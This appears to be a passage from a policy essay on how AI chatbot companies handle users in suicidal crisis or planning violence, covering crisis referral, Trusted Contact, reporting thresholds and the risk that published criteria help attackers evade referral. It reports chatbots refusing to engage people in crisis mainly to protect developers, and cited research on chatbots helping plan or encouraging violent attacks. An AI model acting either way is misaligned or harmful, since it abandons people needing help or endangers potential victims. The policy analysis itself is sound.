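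OpenAI says it does not refer self-harm cases to the police, but a helpline number may not be enough for someone in crisis. *From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) argues that some chatbots refuse to engage with people in crisis mainly to protect their developers from liability. A teenager who mentions suicidal thoughts for the first time and receives a standard message may decide not to mention them again.

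They propose training chatbots to behave more like the teachers, religious leaders and peers who learn to help people in a crisis until they can reach better care. The chatbot would ask directly about the risk, keep talking while it helped the user find support, and perhaps rehearse a call to a crisis line. It would be open about its privacy practices, and would recommend emergency care when necessary even if the user objected. Companies that followed agreed guidelines would get some protection from lawsuits. The proposal has not been tested, and seven of the 14 researchers work or worked for Microsoft, which would benefit from that protection.

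The Jed Foundation's *Open Letter to the AI and Technology Industry* similarly calls for chatbots that guide young people through a safety plan and connect them to a parent, a counsellor or the 988 crisis line with one tap.

A California bill would rely more on interrupting conversations. According to a California State Assembly analysis, a companion chatbot would have to refer a user to 988 after a credible statement of intent to harm themselves or others. After a second such statement within 72 hours, it would have to stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the case. If the review took several hours, a suicidal user would be unable to talk to the chatbot they had chosen to confide in during that time, which is close to the outcome Kaveladze and colleagues want to avoid.

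ChatGPT's Trusted Contact feature lets users choose the contact and gives them some of the control that restricted reporting gives military victims. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), the contact must accept an invitation within a week, and either person can later end the arrangement. OpenAI aims to review possible emergencies in under an hour. ChatGPT first encourages the user to get in touch with the contact and suggests how to begin, so some users can tell the contact themselves before OpenAI does.

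People who confide in an assistant because they have nobody else can't be helped by the feature. It also covers only self-harm. A man who worried about his temper might want his brother to get a similar alert, but the alert would be dangerous if he were angry with his brother.

**Notice after a referral.** If a company promised to tell users when it had reported them to the police, people who had vented about a colleague and received no notice would know that the company had not reported them. This could correct an exaggerated idea of the risk. Notices would also let wrongly reported users complain, which would help to reveal false alarms. But a notice could warn an attacker before the police arrive, so the company would have to wait until the police said it was safe to send one. If the wait were long, users would be much less reassured by not having received a notice.

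Legal privilege prevents a court from demanding certain confidential conversations, such as those between a client and a lawyer. A privilege for chats about health could reassure the women who avoided asking about abortion because they feared a subpoena. But it wouldn't by itself stop a company from volunteering a chat to the police, and it could make it harder for victims' families to prove what a company knew before an attack.

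A narrower protection, modelled on the aviation rules, could let a company warn the police about an imminent attack but prevent prosecutors from using the chat to punish the user. In the Florida case, the sheriff would still have received the warning, but prosecutors couldn't have used the messages to Claude to support the charge. But the FAA's rule excludes crimes, and legislators might not accept a rule that protected someone who had described a planned massacre in detail.

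### Between 988 and 911

"Between 988 and 911", a framework from New York University's Center on Tech Policy, combines several of these ideas. The title refers to the American numbers for the suicide and crisis line and the emergency services. The framework deals with signs of violent planning that appear in a private chat before anyone has made a public threat or clearly broken the law.

According to the Social Science Research Council's summary, the framework separates what companies do themselves from what they tell the government. Companies would refer a case to the authorities only after human review, and only for a credible, specific and imminent threat of serious violence. They would decide how to handle worrying material that wasn't clearly illegal, and could direct people in crisis to the 988 crisis line. They would have to publish and follow a policy for these decisions, with privacy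 protections. They would have no general duty to monitor chats, but the law would hold them accountable for applying their policy in good faith.

A company could therefore be wrong about a user without breaking the law, which reduces the pressure to report every doubtful case. But the threshold might not have covered the Tumbler Ridge killer, because it is close to the standard that OpenAI applied in that case and has since loosened. A company with no duty to monitor could also avoid difficult decisions by looking at fewer chats, although that would give its users more privacy.

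### The case for reporting more

Like Tatiana Tarasoff's parents, the people suing over Tumbler Ridge say that those who knew of the danger did too little. It is hard to answer them by pointing to hypothetical users who might stop talking, when eight people have died. Someone wrongly reported may have a frightening evening with the police but can usually recover. The people in danger never agreed to bear a risk to protect someone else's privacy.

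In letters to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others on December 3, 2026, 21 American prosecutors complained that many companies fail to alert the police to significant risks, according to ABC News' *Prosecutors want safeguards to stop AI chatbots from encouraging gun violence* (2026). They want human reviewers to check high-risk conversations about firearms, and companies to refer serious threats to the police or a mental health crisis team. A crisis team might frighten fewer users than armed officers would.

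The prosecutors also question whether keeping a violent user talking helps. They say some chatbots have encouraged people to shoot. beSpacific's *Killer Apps* summarises research by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which found that eight in ten chatbots were regularly willing to help plan violent attacks. Keeping such conversations confidential protects the planning. Companies can reduce this danger without reporting anyone. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI is restricting details about past mass attacks, whatever the user's age or reason for asking. Historians and novelists will get less help as a result.

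The three programmes are more relevant when there is no immediate threat and a company must decide whether an angry or frightened user is better off with the police, a counsellor or no intervention. None of them is a good argument against reporting an imminent attack. NASA passes on reports of crimes, and German therapists may break confidentiality when there is acute danger of a serious crime.

### What a published threshold gives away

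Published criteria may reassure people who are only venting, but someone who intends to kill a former boss can also learn from them to leave out the name, the gun and the date. California's proposed 72-hour rule would be especially easy to avoid, since a user could wait until the fourth day to repeat a threat.

The two effects work against each other in the earlier invented example, where 300 would-be attackers confided in an assistant despite referral, and talking and referral together prevented 111 attacks. Suppose 50 more confide because the criteria are clear, but referral now prevents only 25% of the harm instead of 30% because some of them hide the details. The number of attacks prevented rises to 114. If referral prevents only 20%, it falls to 98. These totals leave out the harmless users who would also feel freer to talk.

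An attacker who hides the target or the weapon from an assistant will get less useful help with the attack, but the assistant will also have less chance of recognising the problem and talking him out of it. Some people may still reveal these details because they never read the rule or forget it when they are drunk or furious.

A company can explain its reporting policy without publishing every detail. The US tax authorities publish the rules people must follow but keep secret the formula that helps them choose which returns to audit. An AI company could likewise say that it refers only serious, imminent threats to other people, and explain how reviewers decide, without listing the phrases that trigger its software. It can also be useful to announce how a chatbot will respond to some evasions. The prosecutors want a chatbot's crisis protocol to stay on if the user claims to be role-playing,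 and a user who knows about that rule has less reason to try the excuse. The rule would be more frustrating for novelists who use role-play in their work.

Before publishing its threshold for reporting users, a company could estimate how much doing so would help dangerous users avoid referral. It could take past conversations that led to justified referrals, remove the details that the published rule would mention, and mix them with harmless chats. Reviewers who hadn't seen the originals would then decide which ones to refer. If they still caught most of the dangerous users, publishing the rule would probably do little harm. If they missed most of them, the company would have a worst-case estimate, since few real users would edit themselves so carefully.
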